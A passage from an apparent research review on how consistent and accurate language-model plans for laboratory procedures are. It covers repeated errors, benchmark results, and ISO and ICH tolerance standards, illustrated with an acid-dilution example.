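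Each multiple-choice question has one right answer, so knowing more valid plans cannot make a model's correct answers vary. That may be why larger models had a clear advantage on these questions but not on GAIA and τ-bench. To test the effect of knowing more plans, researchers would have to count the distinct valid plans each model produces.

The few available results are mixed. On the robot-deck task described earlier, GPT-5.4 on its own produced fewer distinct valid layouts than the weaker GPT-4o. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, Claude Fable's research plans listed more options than Claude Sonnet's, but were about as similar to one another as Sonnet's were. For the candidate explanations in two experiments, the average similarity between plans (F1) was 0.61 and 0.86 for Fable, and 0.64 and 0.84 for Sonnet. For the methods of analysis, it was 0.66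 and 0.68 for Fable, and 0.58 and 0.66 for Sonnet.

### Separating size from other differences

Most of these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their commercial models, and a small model from 2024 differs from a large one from 2026 in training as well as size. The models can also run on different software and hardware. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at a sampling temperature of zero, GPT-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. It suggests that some of the variation comes from the software and hardware that run the models.

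Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made a cleaner comparison with Qwen3, a family of models that share a design and come in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Here, bias is the part of the error that repeats across answers, and variance is the part that changes between them. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or increased with model size, although the researchers describe that trend as noisy.

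Variance can make up a larger share of a larger model's error even when its answers vary less, because total error falls as models grow. For example, if variance is 25 percent of a small model's error of 0.40 and 40 percent of a larger model's error of 0.20, the variance falls from 0.10 to 0.08. The prompts also contained different sets of example questions, so some of the variance comes from differences between prompts.

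When several models answered the same question repeatedly, variance made up more of the error in the longer half of the answers than in the shorter half, although accuracy was similar in both. Variance also made up more of the error in coding tasks that took more actions. This is a reason to expect more variation in a 90-step procedure than in a six-step one, whatever the model's size.

A newer model is not necessarily more consistent. Across the 24 months of releases that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly.

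Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable overall in the same study, but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. After adjusting for success rates, Zhou and colleagues found almost no average difference between four reasoning models and 12 others in the gap between average success and success in all five runs. DeepSeek-R1's gap was 4.4 points smaller than its success rate predicted, while Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on had a gap 3.0 points larger than predicted. Four models are too few to rule out a general effect.

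Further training can change how stable a model's answers are without changing its size. Pinhanez and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. It gave stable answers to 53 percent of the questions, compared with 79 percent for the instruction-trained version.

Specialised training can also make a small model a better planner. *PLASMA* (Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2023) trained small models on plans for everyday activities, such as seeing a film, and added a second model to check each step. Human raters gave plans from the best version, which had 11 billion parameters, an average of 4.58 out of 5. Plans written by people scored 4.57, and plans from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored up to 4.90. The experiment measured the quality of plans, not their consistency, but it shows that size is a poor guide to planning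 ability when models are trained differently.

### Newer models and laboratory tasks

Some recent models are very stable on tasks within their ability. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra operated a computer to complete 50 tasks, five times each. It fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Its average success rate was 87.2 percent, 3.2 points higher than the 84 percent of tasks it solved every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same average success rate on the programming problems, but its gap was 11.2 points. The two models did different tasks, so this does not show which is steadier.

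Less capable models were also less consistent in two other recent experiments. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents judge three times whether the same simulated financial data contained a predictable pattern. When the data contained a weak pattern, all three conclusions matched in 85 percent of cases for Opus, 70 percent for both Sol and Terra, and 15 percent for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Conclusions chosen by coin toss would all match 25 percent of the time, so with only 20 data sets, Qwen3-32B's result is compatible with guessing.

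*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) also concludes that variation falls as capability rises, based on agents that speed up programs for graphics chips. But each group of GPT-5-mini results combined five altered versions of the agent with a single repeat, so some of the variation came from changes to the agent.

No published study appears to have run small and large models of the same family repeatedly on full laboratory procedures and compared the plans step by step. The closest is *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 149 problems that arise when a scientist adapts a published protocol. Most of the problems were in biology, and only one concerned chemical synthesis. Each model answered every problem ten times. The researchers then calculated how many of the points a model lost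 on average it would recover if only its best answer to each problem counted. A model that gave ten equally good answers would recover none.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 59.2 percent, and recovered 39.5 percent of the missing points. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, three models of one generation from the same company, had a similar spread and recovered between 19.6 and 22.5 percent. Kimi K3 scored about the same as Sol on a single attempt but recovered 31.5 percent, because some of its answers were weaker and others more complete. The model with the highest average was therefore not the most consistent. Some of the spread may come from the language model that graded the answers.

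*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same company, replaced the grader with a simulator for most tasks. Eight systems had to write protocols for building plasmids, which are small rings of DNA, from a list of available materials. A protocol passed if the simulator could run it and obtained exactly the right plasmid, by any method. Each system attempted each of 50 such tasks ten times. The last column is calculated from the other two.

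| System | Average success | Tasks solved at least once | Successes per ten attempts on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.0% | 36 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.0% | 29 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.4% | 33 | 2.5 |

Opus succeeded more often than Sol on a single attempt, but Sol solved more tasks at least once. Opus would therefore be better for a scientist who asks for one protocol, and Sol for one who can test ten in a simulator. Even GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the eight models, failed on more than 60% of its attempts at the tasks it was able to solve.

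## When a model repeats the same mistake

A careful user will notice that something is wrong if a model calls for 55.6 mL of acid in one run and 27.8 mL in the next, but comparing the runs won't reveal an error if the model calls for 27.8 mL every time.

### Four combinations

Stability and correctness are separate properties, so they can combine in four ways. The table gives an example of each combination from diluting 18 M sulfuric acid.

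| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 55.6 mL of acid in every run | 27.8 mL of acid in every run |
| Unstable | Water measured before putting on protective equipment in some runs, after it in others | 27.8 mL of acid in one run, 111 mL in another |

Many sets of runs also contain a mixture of right and wrong plans.

Plans that differ between runs can all be correct only where a task has several good answers, as with the order of the first two steps. The acid volume has one correct value, so if two runs differ by more than the tolerance, at least one is wrong, and a reader can tell this without knowing the correct volume. But matching volumes don't show that either run is correct, because both may contain the same error.

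Agreement between repeated runs is stronger evidence that an answer is right when a model's errors vary from run to run. Suppose a model always answers 90 of 100 calculations correctly. If its errors on the other ten vary, ten runs of each calculation will agree only on the 90 it gets right. But if it repeats the same wrong answer to each of the ten, the runs will agree on all 100. A unanimous answer then has a 90 percent chance of being right, the same as a single answer.

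### Why runs share errors

Every run of a model uses the same parameters, so identical requests start from the same probabilities. Suppose that a model gives the wrong volume, 27.8 mL, a probability of 60 percent and the correct volume, 55.6 mL, a probability of 40 percent. The wrong volume will then win a majority vote 65 percent of the time with three runs, 75 percent with 11 and 98 percent with 101. More runs make the vote more likely to select the model's most probable answer, which in this case is wrong.

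In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers can be explained by a model's preference for particular wrong options. They simulated independent answers in which each question had its own popular wrong options, estimated from separate runs. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and 59 to 78 percent on competition mathematics. For five open models, it reproduced almost all of the agreement. Independent runs of the same model can therefore agree on a wrong answer.

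In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how well agreement among answers predicts correctness. Participants in a graduate computer science course had collected 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. Ding added a smaller check of Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 questions. The table shows how often the most common answer was wrong on GPQA Diamond.

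| Model | All questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

Every model had a lower error rate when agreement was high, but GPT-4.1's was only four points lower. These rates do not apply to laboratory procedures, because the questions are unusually hard and have only four options. Some of the agreement also came from an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before for only 56 percent of questions.

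Models also repeat errors when many answers are possible. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models to follow paths in images and give a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the model.

A more repeatable model can have more of these fixed errors. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports a legal classification test of 30 items. Jev and Astra each repeated one label for 28 items, but Jev's label was wrong on five of them and Astra's on six. Sonnet repeated one label for only 25 items, and just one of those labels was wrong. The test is small, but choosing a system by repeatability alone would have ruled out the one with the fewest persistent errors.

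#### Asking a different model

A second model has different parameters, so its errors may differ too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model is wrong 10 percent of the time, both are wrong 1 percent of the time when their errors are independent (ρ = 0), 3.7 percent when ρ is 0.3, and 10 percent when ρ is 1.

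Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open models on true and false claims. They used *probes*, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Ding also found that models from different companies share errors. On the 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice the rate expected by chance.

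Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. For example, a model that accepts both "72 is greater than 61" and "61 is greater than 72" must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes and found that such contradictions in written answers exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that two models shared. The check misses a model that accepts only the false claim, because its answers don't contradict each other.

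### One wrong molecular weight, ten times

*Leveraging GPT-4 to transform chemistry from paper to practice* (Zhang, Guy and colleagues, 2024) contains a clear example of a repeated error. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn published syntheses into instructions for an automated reactor, the Mettler Toledo EasyMax. They used one prompt to get numbered steps with calculated amounts, and another to turn those steps into a script for the reactor's software. They ran three syntheses this way, adding some of the chemicals by hand, and confirmed that the products formed.

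Repeatability was tested on a fourth, longer procedure with 18 operations, including nine additions of chemicals. Across the five consecutive conversations compared, the operations stayed the same and only units and decimal places varied. But in all ten conversations checked for molecular weights, GPT-4 gave the same wrong value for 5,6-dichloropyrazine-2,3-dicarbonitrile, one of the starting materials.

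The molecular weight is the mass of one mole in grams, or equivalently of one millimole (mmol) in milligrams. To find how much to weigh out, a chemist multiplies it by the number of millimoles:

Correct: 0.60 mmol × 199.00 mg/mmol = 119.40 mg

GPT-4: 0.60 mmol × 230.02 mg/mmol = 138.01 mg

GPT-4 used the right equation and multiplied correctly, but its result, 138.01 mg, was about 16 percent too high. The published procedure uses slightly less of this substance (0.60 mmol) than of another ingredient, benzylamine (0.65 mmol). GPT-4's amount, 0.69 mmol, would be slightly more than the amount of benzylamine.

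Repeating the request an eleventh time would probably have given 230.02 again. The reactor software would not have caught the mistake either, because it reports errors in the format of a script, and 138.01 mg is a valid entry. A database lookup would have caught it, as would adding up the atoms. The molecule has six carbon, four nitrogen and two chlorine atoms:

6 × 12.011 + 4 × 14.007 + 2 × 35.453 = 199.00

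Zhang, Guy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have misidentified the formula, and note that it did not search the web. Telling it to search for the molecular weight or giving it the formula fixed the problem. GPT-4 gave correct weights for the other four substances in the same check, including phenol and zinc, so a spot check of one familiar chemical could easily have missed the error.

Other errors in the same experiment were less stable and easier to find. Scripts for the long procedure often stopped early or left out steps because the full script needed more tokens than GPT-4 could write in one answer. Asking for the full procedure usually restored what was missing.

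The amount of 4-fluorobenzaldehyde also varies in the same paper's supplement, among three Python scripts for one of the shorter syntheses, each written for a different program. Two scripts call for 2.4822 g and the third for 2802.2 mg, or 13 percent more. That error is nearly as large as the one in the longer procedure, but comparing the three scripts reveals it.

### Stable lists of the wrong genes

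Models newer than GPT-4 can also repeat the same wrong answer. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on how gene activity differed between lung tumours and lymph nodes. The models had to select genes using only the table. This is data analysis rather than a laboratory procedure, but the answers can be checked against results from standard statistical software.

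Each model received every prompt ten times at a sampling temperature of zero. Riasat compared lists of genes with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one, giving 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Each model's lists were identical or nearly so from run to run. The table shows how well the lists matched the reference. A smaller adjusted p-value means stronger statistical evidence.

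| Task | Genes in the reference | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Adjusted p-value above 0.05, up to 0.10 | 35 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Best 20 of 127 borderline genes | 20 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The middle row is the clearest test because a model only had to read one column and keep the values in a given range. Gemini's result is consistent with a list of about 125 genes that included all 35 correct ones and about 90 incorrect ones.

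The scores in the other rows are harder to interpret. No gene met the strict threshold, so the correct answer was an empty list, and listing even one gene would lower the score from 1 to 0. In the last task, models were asked to weigh the size of each gene's change as well as its p-value, but the reference ranked genes by p-value alone. GPT-5.2's score of 0.14 may therefore reflect a different reading of the request.

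When asked for a ranked list, Claude also returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. Together with zero overlap on every task, this could mean the table did not reach the model in a usable form. Ten matching runs would not reveal such a fault either.

Sampling at temperature zero probably contributed to the high stability. Lowering the temperature can increase agreement without making the answers more accurate, as can the training penalty for disagreement between chemical notations.

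### How correct current plans are

The earlier results come from *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 27,000 biology protocols written by people and turned them into several kinds of test, each with about 1,000 examples. It tested ten general models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

The best model answered 70 percent of questions about protocols correctly, and models did worse on numerical details than on operations. When asked to reorder shuffled steps, the best model recovered the exact sequence 51.8 percent of the time. Its Kendall's tau was 0.81, so it usually ordered pairs of steps correctly even when the whole sequence was wrong.

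Writing protocols was harder. The best of the ten models covered 42.8 percent of the steps in the reference, and only 20 to 32 percent of the steps each model wrote matched a reference step. An agent with access to relevant protocols from the collection covered 62 percent. These figures are approximate because the researchers counted two steps as matching if their embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.7, so a step with a wrong amount can count as a match while a sound alternative does not.

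The best evidence on more recent models comes from BenchBench-Protocol, the 149-task benchmark described in the previous section. The laboratory software company Benchling published it in August 2026. Sivakumar and colleagues based the tasks on changes that scientists had made to published protocols for their own experiments. At least two scientists with doctorates and three years of laboratory experience reviewed each task. The models could search the internet and ran at their highest reasoning settings.

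Each task has a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should cover. A grading model gives each point 0 for a miss, 1 for partial credit or 2 for full credit. If sᵢ is the mark for point i and wᵢ is its importance, then

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ 2wᵢ

Claude Opus 5 averaged 59.2 percent, while the other eight models scored between 34.1 and 47.1 percent. These results do not cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better. The table shows how the average score rises if someone who knows the rubric picks the best of several answers.

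| Model | One answer | Best of two | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 65.1% | 71.4% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 50.9% | 55.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 52.8% | 59.2% | 62.8% |

Even the best of ten answers from GPT-5.6 Sol missed 42.5 percent of the available credit on average. These losses may not all come from repeated mistakes, because another answer may have covered a point that the best one missed. But the small gain from repeated attempts suggests that many omissions recur.

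In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Ashu Singhal, Benchling's president and one of the benchmark's creators, describes typical failures. Some answers treat a measurement as the final result without accounting for how the instrument was calibrated. Others treat a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it isn't, or miss a small change in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. Singhal attributes these gaps to training on the clean results in published papers. If that is right, models from different companies are likely to have the same gaps, since they are trained on much of the same literature.

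### What a rubric score means at the bench

A score of 59.2 percent is the weighted share of rubric points earned, not the share of answers that would work in a laboratory. Suppose a rubric for the acid dilution gives a weight of 4 to adding water before acid, 4 to the acid volume, 1 to cooling and 1 to the label. A plan that adds the acid first but is otherwise perfect scores 60 percent, although it is dangerous. A plan that omits only the label scores 90 percent.

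A low score does not always mean failure. Each rubric is based on a scientist's modification, so an answer that solves the problem in another sound way may lose points. Some tasks are mainly about what to record, such as batch numbers and instrument settings. An answer that leaves these out may still lead to a successful experiment, but one that is harder to repeat. Only 14 of the 149 tasks are mainly about adapting a procedure in enough detail to carry it out. In many of the others, the model has to check a plan, interpret a result or find the cause of a failure.

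The score also depends on the grader. Sivakumar and colleagues graded the tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra, then had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 of them. The two gave the same mark 81 percent of the time and almost never differed by more than one level. But Claude's grading raised the average across models from 41.4 to 47.1 percent and Claude's own score from 55.0 to 65.6 percent. The top five models stayed in the same order, so the ranking near the top is more reliable than the exact percentages.

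Sivakumar and colleagues did not have scientists attempt the tasks, so nobody knows whether an expert would score higher or lower than 59.2 percent. They also chose difficult tasks, and models may do better on routine changes. In practice, a scientist can answer a model's questions and reject poor suggestions, but the benchmark allowed only one reply.

Nobody carried out the models' answers in a laboratory either. A randomised trial by Active Site and METR came closer to measuring practical benefit. Buntz (2026) reports in *Benchling envisions vibe coding cutting R&D app development time* that novices in the trial completed laboratory work from start to finish at similar rates with and without a language model. The result may not apply to experienced scientists, who can more easily recognise a bad suggestion, including one that a model makes every time.

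## How much variation is acceptable

A laboratory that uses a model's plans has to decide how far they may differ from a plan it has approved. For the acid dilution, a single similarity cut-off does not separate harmless changes from dangerous ones. By normalised edit distance, a plan without protective equipment is 83 percent similar to PWACFL, so it would pass a cut-off of 80 percent. A plan that starts with labelling is harmless but only 67 percent similar, so it would fail. Lowering the cut-off to 60 percent would let that plan pass, but it would also accept a plan that adds acid before water, which is 67 percent similar.

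A single cut-off on the spread of amounts works no better, because a coefficient of variation of 17 percent in the starting water matters less than one of 4.7 percent in the acid. Each step therefore needs its own tolerance, based on how a change in that step affects the result and safety.

### A tolerance for each step

Some parts of a step can vary freely, some can vary within a range, and some are fixed. The table sorts the parts of the dilution step into these three groups for a laboratory that needs a concentration within 2 percent of 1 M.

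| Step | Free to vary | Variable within a range | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: protective equipment | Before or after measuring the water | | On before anyone handles acid |
| W: starting water | Before or after protective equipment | Amount, up to about 940 mL | In the vessel before the acid |
| A: acid | | Volume, 54.4 to 56.7 mL | Slow addition, with stirring |
| C: cooling | | Duration, with a minimum but no maximum | After the acid, before filling to the mark |
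| F: filling to the mark | | Final volume, 980 to 1,020 mL | After cooling |
| L: label | Timing | | Present |

The same step can appear in several columns. The label can go on at any time, but a plan can't leave it out. The starting water has an upper limit because the acid has to fit below the 1-litre mark, and a lower limit for safety, because a smaller amount of water gets hotter.

The range for the acid comes from the dilution equation. If the stock is exactly 18 M and the final volume exactly 1 litre, the limits are

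0.98 M × 1000 mL ÷ 18 M = 54.4 mL

1.02 M × 1000 mL ÷ 18 M = 56.7 mL

The five plans from Model 2, the invented model with imprecise volumes, called for 52, 59, 55, 57 and 55 mL, so only the two with 55 mL are acceptable. The 2 percent limit comes from the purpose of the solution. A chemist who only needs to make another mixture acidic might accept 10 percent, which allows 50.0 to 61.1 mL, and then all five plans would pass. Adding the acid before the water would be unacceptable for any purpose.

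The acceptable range also has to cover the equipment's error. If a measuring cylinder can be off by 1 mL in either direction, the plan has to call for between 55.4 and 55.7 mL. A plan that rounds the volume to 55 mL can fail, even though exactly 55 mL would be acceptable, because the chemist might pour 54 mL and end up with a 0.97 M solution.

### When one tolerance depends on another

The limits for the acid and the final volume each assume that everything else is exact. A plan that uses 56.7 mL of acid and a final volume of 980 mL stays within both limits but produces a 1.04 M solution, twice as far from the target as the laboratory allows. Halving the ranges, to 55.0–56.1 mL of acid and a final volume of 990–1,010 mL, keeps even the worst combination between 0.98 and 1.02 M.

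Drug manufacturers deal with the same problem on a larger scale. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common guidelines for them and their regulators, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes for American companies. One of these, *Q8(R2) Pharmaceutical Development* (2009), defines a *proven acceptable range* as a range for one parameter that gives a satisfactory product while the other parameters stay constant. It warns that several such ranges do not add up to a *design space*, the set of combinations of parameter values that a company has shown to work.

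One FDA example involves two production settings for a tablet that has to dissolve well enough. When the first setting is 46, the second can be anywhere from 0 to 1.5. A company may prefer a simpler rule that allows any combination of a first setting from 44 to 53 and a second from 0 to 1.1. This rule excludes some settings that would have worked, but operators can follow it without a calculation. A laboratory that checks plans from a model could also use fixed ranges, which would make checking simpler but could reject some plans that would have worked.

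The acceptable range also depends on the concentration of the stock acid. For 18.5 M acid, the range is 53.0 to 55.1 mL, so a reviewer has to judge the volume together with the stock concentration and check that concentration against the bottle on the shelf.

A tolerance can also apply to the course of a process. In another FDA example, a drying step has to end with a moisture content of 1 to 2 percent, but the moisture also has to stay within upper and lower limits throughout the step, because straying outside them can create impurities or wear down the particles. The required order for combining acid and water in the dilution is a limit of this kind.

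### How laboratories set limits for human methods

Chemists who repeat a measurement also get different results, and ISO has rules for deciding when two results are too far apart. Besides the repeatability conditions described earlier, ISO defines *reproducibility* conditions, in which the laboratories, operators and equipment differ. To estimate the spread of results under both sets of conditions, several laboratories each measure the same sample repeatedly.

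The *repeatability limit*, r, is the difference that two results from the same laboratory should stay within 95 percent of the time. If one result has a standard deviation of σᵣ, the difference between two has a standard deviation of √2 × σᵣ. For a normal distribution, 95 percent of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, so

r = 1.96 × √2 × σᵣ ≈ 2.8 σᵣ

ISO rounds the factor to 2.8 to give non-statisticians a rule of thumb. The *reproducibility limit*, R, is 2.8 times the standard deviation across laboratories, σ_R. As *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725* (2026) explains, its square is the sum of two variances:

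σ_R² = σ_L² + σᵣ²

Here σ_L² is the variance between laboratories. For a model, each wording of a request can take the place of a laboratory. If the acid volume has a standard deviation of 0.3 mL within a wording and 0.4 mL between wordings, the combined standard deviation is 0.5 mL, so r is about 0.8 mL and R is 1.4 mL.

These limits describe how much results normally differ, not how much difference is acceptable. For example, if a model's acid volumes had a standard deviation of 5 mL, r would be 14 mL, and two plans whose volumes differed by 10 mL would count as normal.

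The ICH guidelines on analytical procedures, the methods for testing drugs, base acceptable variation on the procedure's purpose. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) calls for setting acceptance criteria before the tests begin, and these can differ with the purpose and the technology. To measure repeatability, a company makes at least six determinations at the target concentration or at least nine across the whole range. It can judge accuracy and precision separately or against one combined criterion.

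A criterion that combines systematic error and scatter suits the acid volume, because a systematic error leaves less room for scatter. If the average is exactly right and the volumes are normally distributed, 95 percent of plans will stay within the 2 percent tolerance as long as the standard deviation is no more than 0.57 mL. If the average is 1 percent too high, the standard deviation can be no more than about 0.34 mL for the same share of plans to stay within tolerance.

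In a *robustness* test, chemists deliberately change a parameter to find out how much it can vary. According to EMA's *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023), they should choose the parameters most likely to affect the result, based on prior knowledge and a risk assessment. Afterwards, a company may fix some parameters at a single value, give others a proven acceptable range, and define a combined region for those that depend on each other.

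### What carries over to plans from a model

The most useful part of this practice is setting the criterion before seeing the plans. A laboratory that looks at ten plans and then decides whether the spread seems reasonable will be tempted to accept whatever it got. EMA also notes that a change to a validated procedure may require partial or full revalidation, and an update to the model is such a change.

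Robustness tests also apply to procedures planned by language models, but they have to vary both the procedure and the request given to the model. A chemist can test the procedure's tolerance by making the solution with 54.4 mL of acid and again with 56.7 mL, and measuring both. Rewording the request shows how widely the model's plans vary. The laboratory needs both results because variation in the plans is acceptable only if it falls within the procedure's tolerance. For dangerous steps, the limit has to come from existing knowledge, since nobody should experiment with adding the acid first. The FDA likewise considers it helpful, but not essential, to determine the point at which a process fails.

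The statistics carry over less well, because ISO assumes roughly normally distributed results and a model's answers can fall into clusters. If half the plans call for 55.6 mL and half for 54.1 mL, as in the earlier example, the standard deviation is 0.75 mL and r is 2.1 mL. No two plans can differ by more than 1.5 mL, so the rule would never flag a pair as suspect, even though one of the two volumes is wrong for the bottle in use.

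ISO's remedy for two results that differ by more than r fails in a similar way. If further tests are inexpensive, ISO recommends running two more, and the laboratory reports the median if all four results are still too spread out. If four plans call for 55.6, 55.6, 27.8 and 27.8 mL, the median is 41.7 mL, which appears in none of the plans and would produce a 0.75 M solution.

A more basic difference is that a validated method has a fixed text, so the variation across six determinations comes from carrying it out. A model writes a new procedure on each run, and each one may contain an error that the others don't. If a laboratory saves one checked plan and reuses it, the procedure is fixed again, which is the situation the guidelines were written for.

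### How many runs it takes to rule out a rare failure

Six determinations can give a rough idea of how much a volume varies, but six runs are far too few to rule out an occasional dangerous plan. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

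(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Surgeons have a simpler version, the *rule of three*, in which the upper bound is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is accurate for more than about 30 cases.

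| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three | Chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

A model that writes five good plans in a row could still fail nearly half the time. Even after 300 good plans in a row, it could still add the acid first in one plan in 100. If one of the 300 plans fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 percent.

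The bound also depends on noticing every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a reviewer overlooks half of the dangerous plans, 300 runs without a reported failure show only that the true rate of dangerous plans is below about 2 percent. The result also holds only for the wording, model version and procedure tested.

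Some failures are too serious for a bound of 1 percent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. A laboratory would need about 300,000 failure-free runs of each procedure to demonstrate that by repetition alone.

Checking every plan for the dangerous variant takes far less work than relying on repeated runs alone. Suppose that 300 runs produce no plan that puts the acid in first, so the rate of such plans is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The laboratory then writes 300 faulty plans, and a program that checks the order of the steps catches all of them, so its miss rate is below 1 percent with the same confidence. If the planted errors resemble real ones, fewer than one plan in 10,000 will be dangerous and get past the check. Showing the same with repeated runs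 alone would take about 30,000 attempts. The calculation is slightly generous because both bounds have to hold. The check also works only for dangers that someone has thought of, whereas reading many varied plans can reveal unexpected ones.

### Proposed frameworks for language models

Researchers have begun to adapt these ideas to language models, mostly outside chemistry. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models applies the two terms to medical reasoning. For each, it measures how similar the answers are in meaning and how stable the process of choosing tokens is. Answers varied less for real cases of rare disease than for medical exam questions. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility was correlated with diagnostic accuracy, so a limit on variation would not have selected the more accurate answers.

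Repeating a test with only one prompt and model can make results look more stable than they are. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of language learners' replies, using 12 combinations of prompt and model with five runs each. Within each combination, agreement between runs was between 0.91 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the models ranked the replies differently, and this was the largest source of error, at 9.5 percent of the total variance. Average ratings also depended on the choice of model, with 2.41 the lowest and 2.97 the highest, and on the prompt, where the lowest was 2.47 and the highest 3.04.

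*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, offers a way to decide whether a test needs more runs or more models. It uses a coefficient from *generalizability theory*, a branch of statistics that divides variation among its sources:

G = σ_P² ÷ (σ_P² + σ_PI² ÷ n_I + σ_PM² ÷ n_M + σ_ε² ÷ (n_I × n_M))

The coefficient G is the share of variation that reflects real differences between prompts. The rest is variation between runs (σ_PI²), variation between models (σ_PM²) and residual variation (σ_ε²), with n_I runs of each of n_M models. Suppose the variance between prompts is 8 and the other three variances are 1, 1 and 2, in that order. One run of one model gives a G of 0.67, and ten runs raise it to 0.86. More runs can't raise it above 0.89, because they don't reduce the variation between models. Ten runs of each of three models give 0.94.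 A laboratory that will only ever use one model can ignore the variation between models, but it could include variation between prompt wordings instead.

These frameworks help a laboratory measure variation, but the laboratory still has to decide how much to accept. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to regular use. It gives no numbers, but says the requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

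A single limit on variation for all laboratory plans would be hard to justify. Even in this six-step procedure, the limit on the acid volume depends on the purpose of the solution, the strength of the stock and the accuracy of the cylinder.

### When variety is useful

If several methods are valid, a model that always proposes the same one is not necessarily better than one that varies. EMA accepts that more than one analytical technique may meet the same performance criteria. A laboratory that lacks a piece of equipment or a reagent benefits from seeing an alternative. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* similarly argues that agents may cope better with unexpected obstacles if they explore several routes. It lets users leave the similarity of action sequences out of the reliability score when they value that flexibility.

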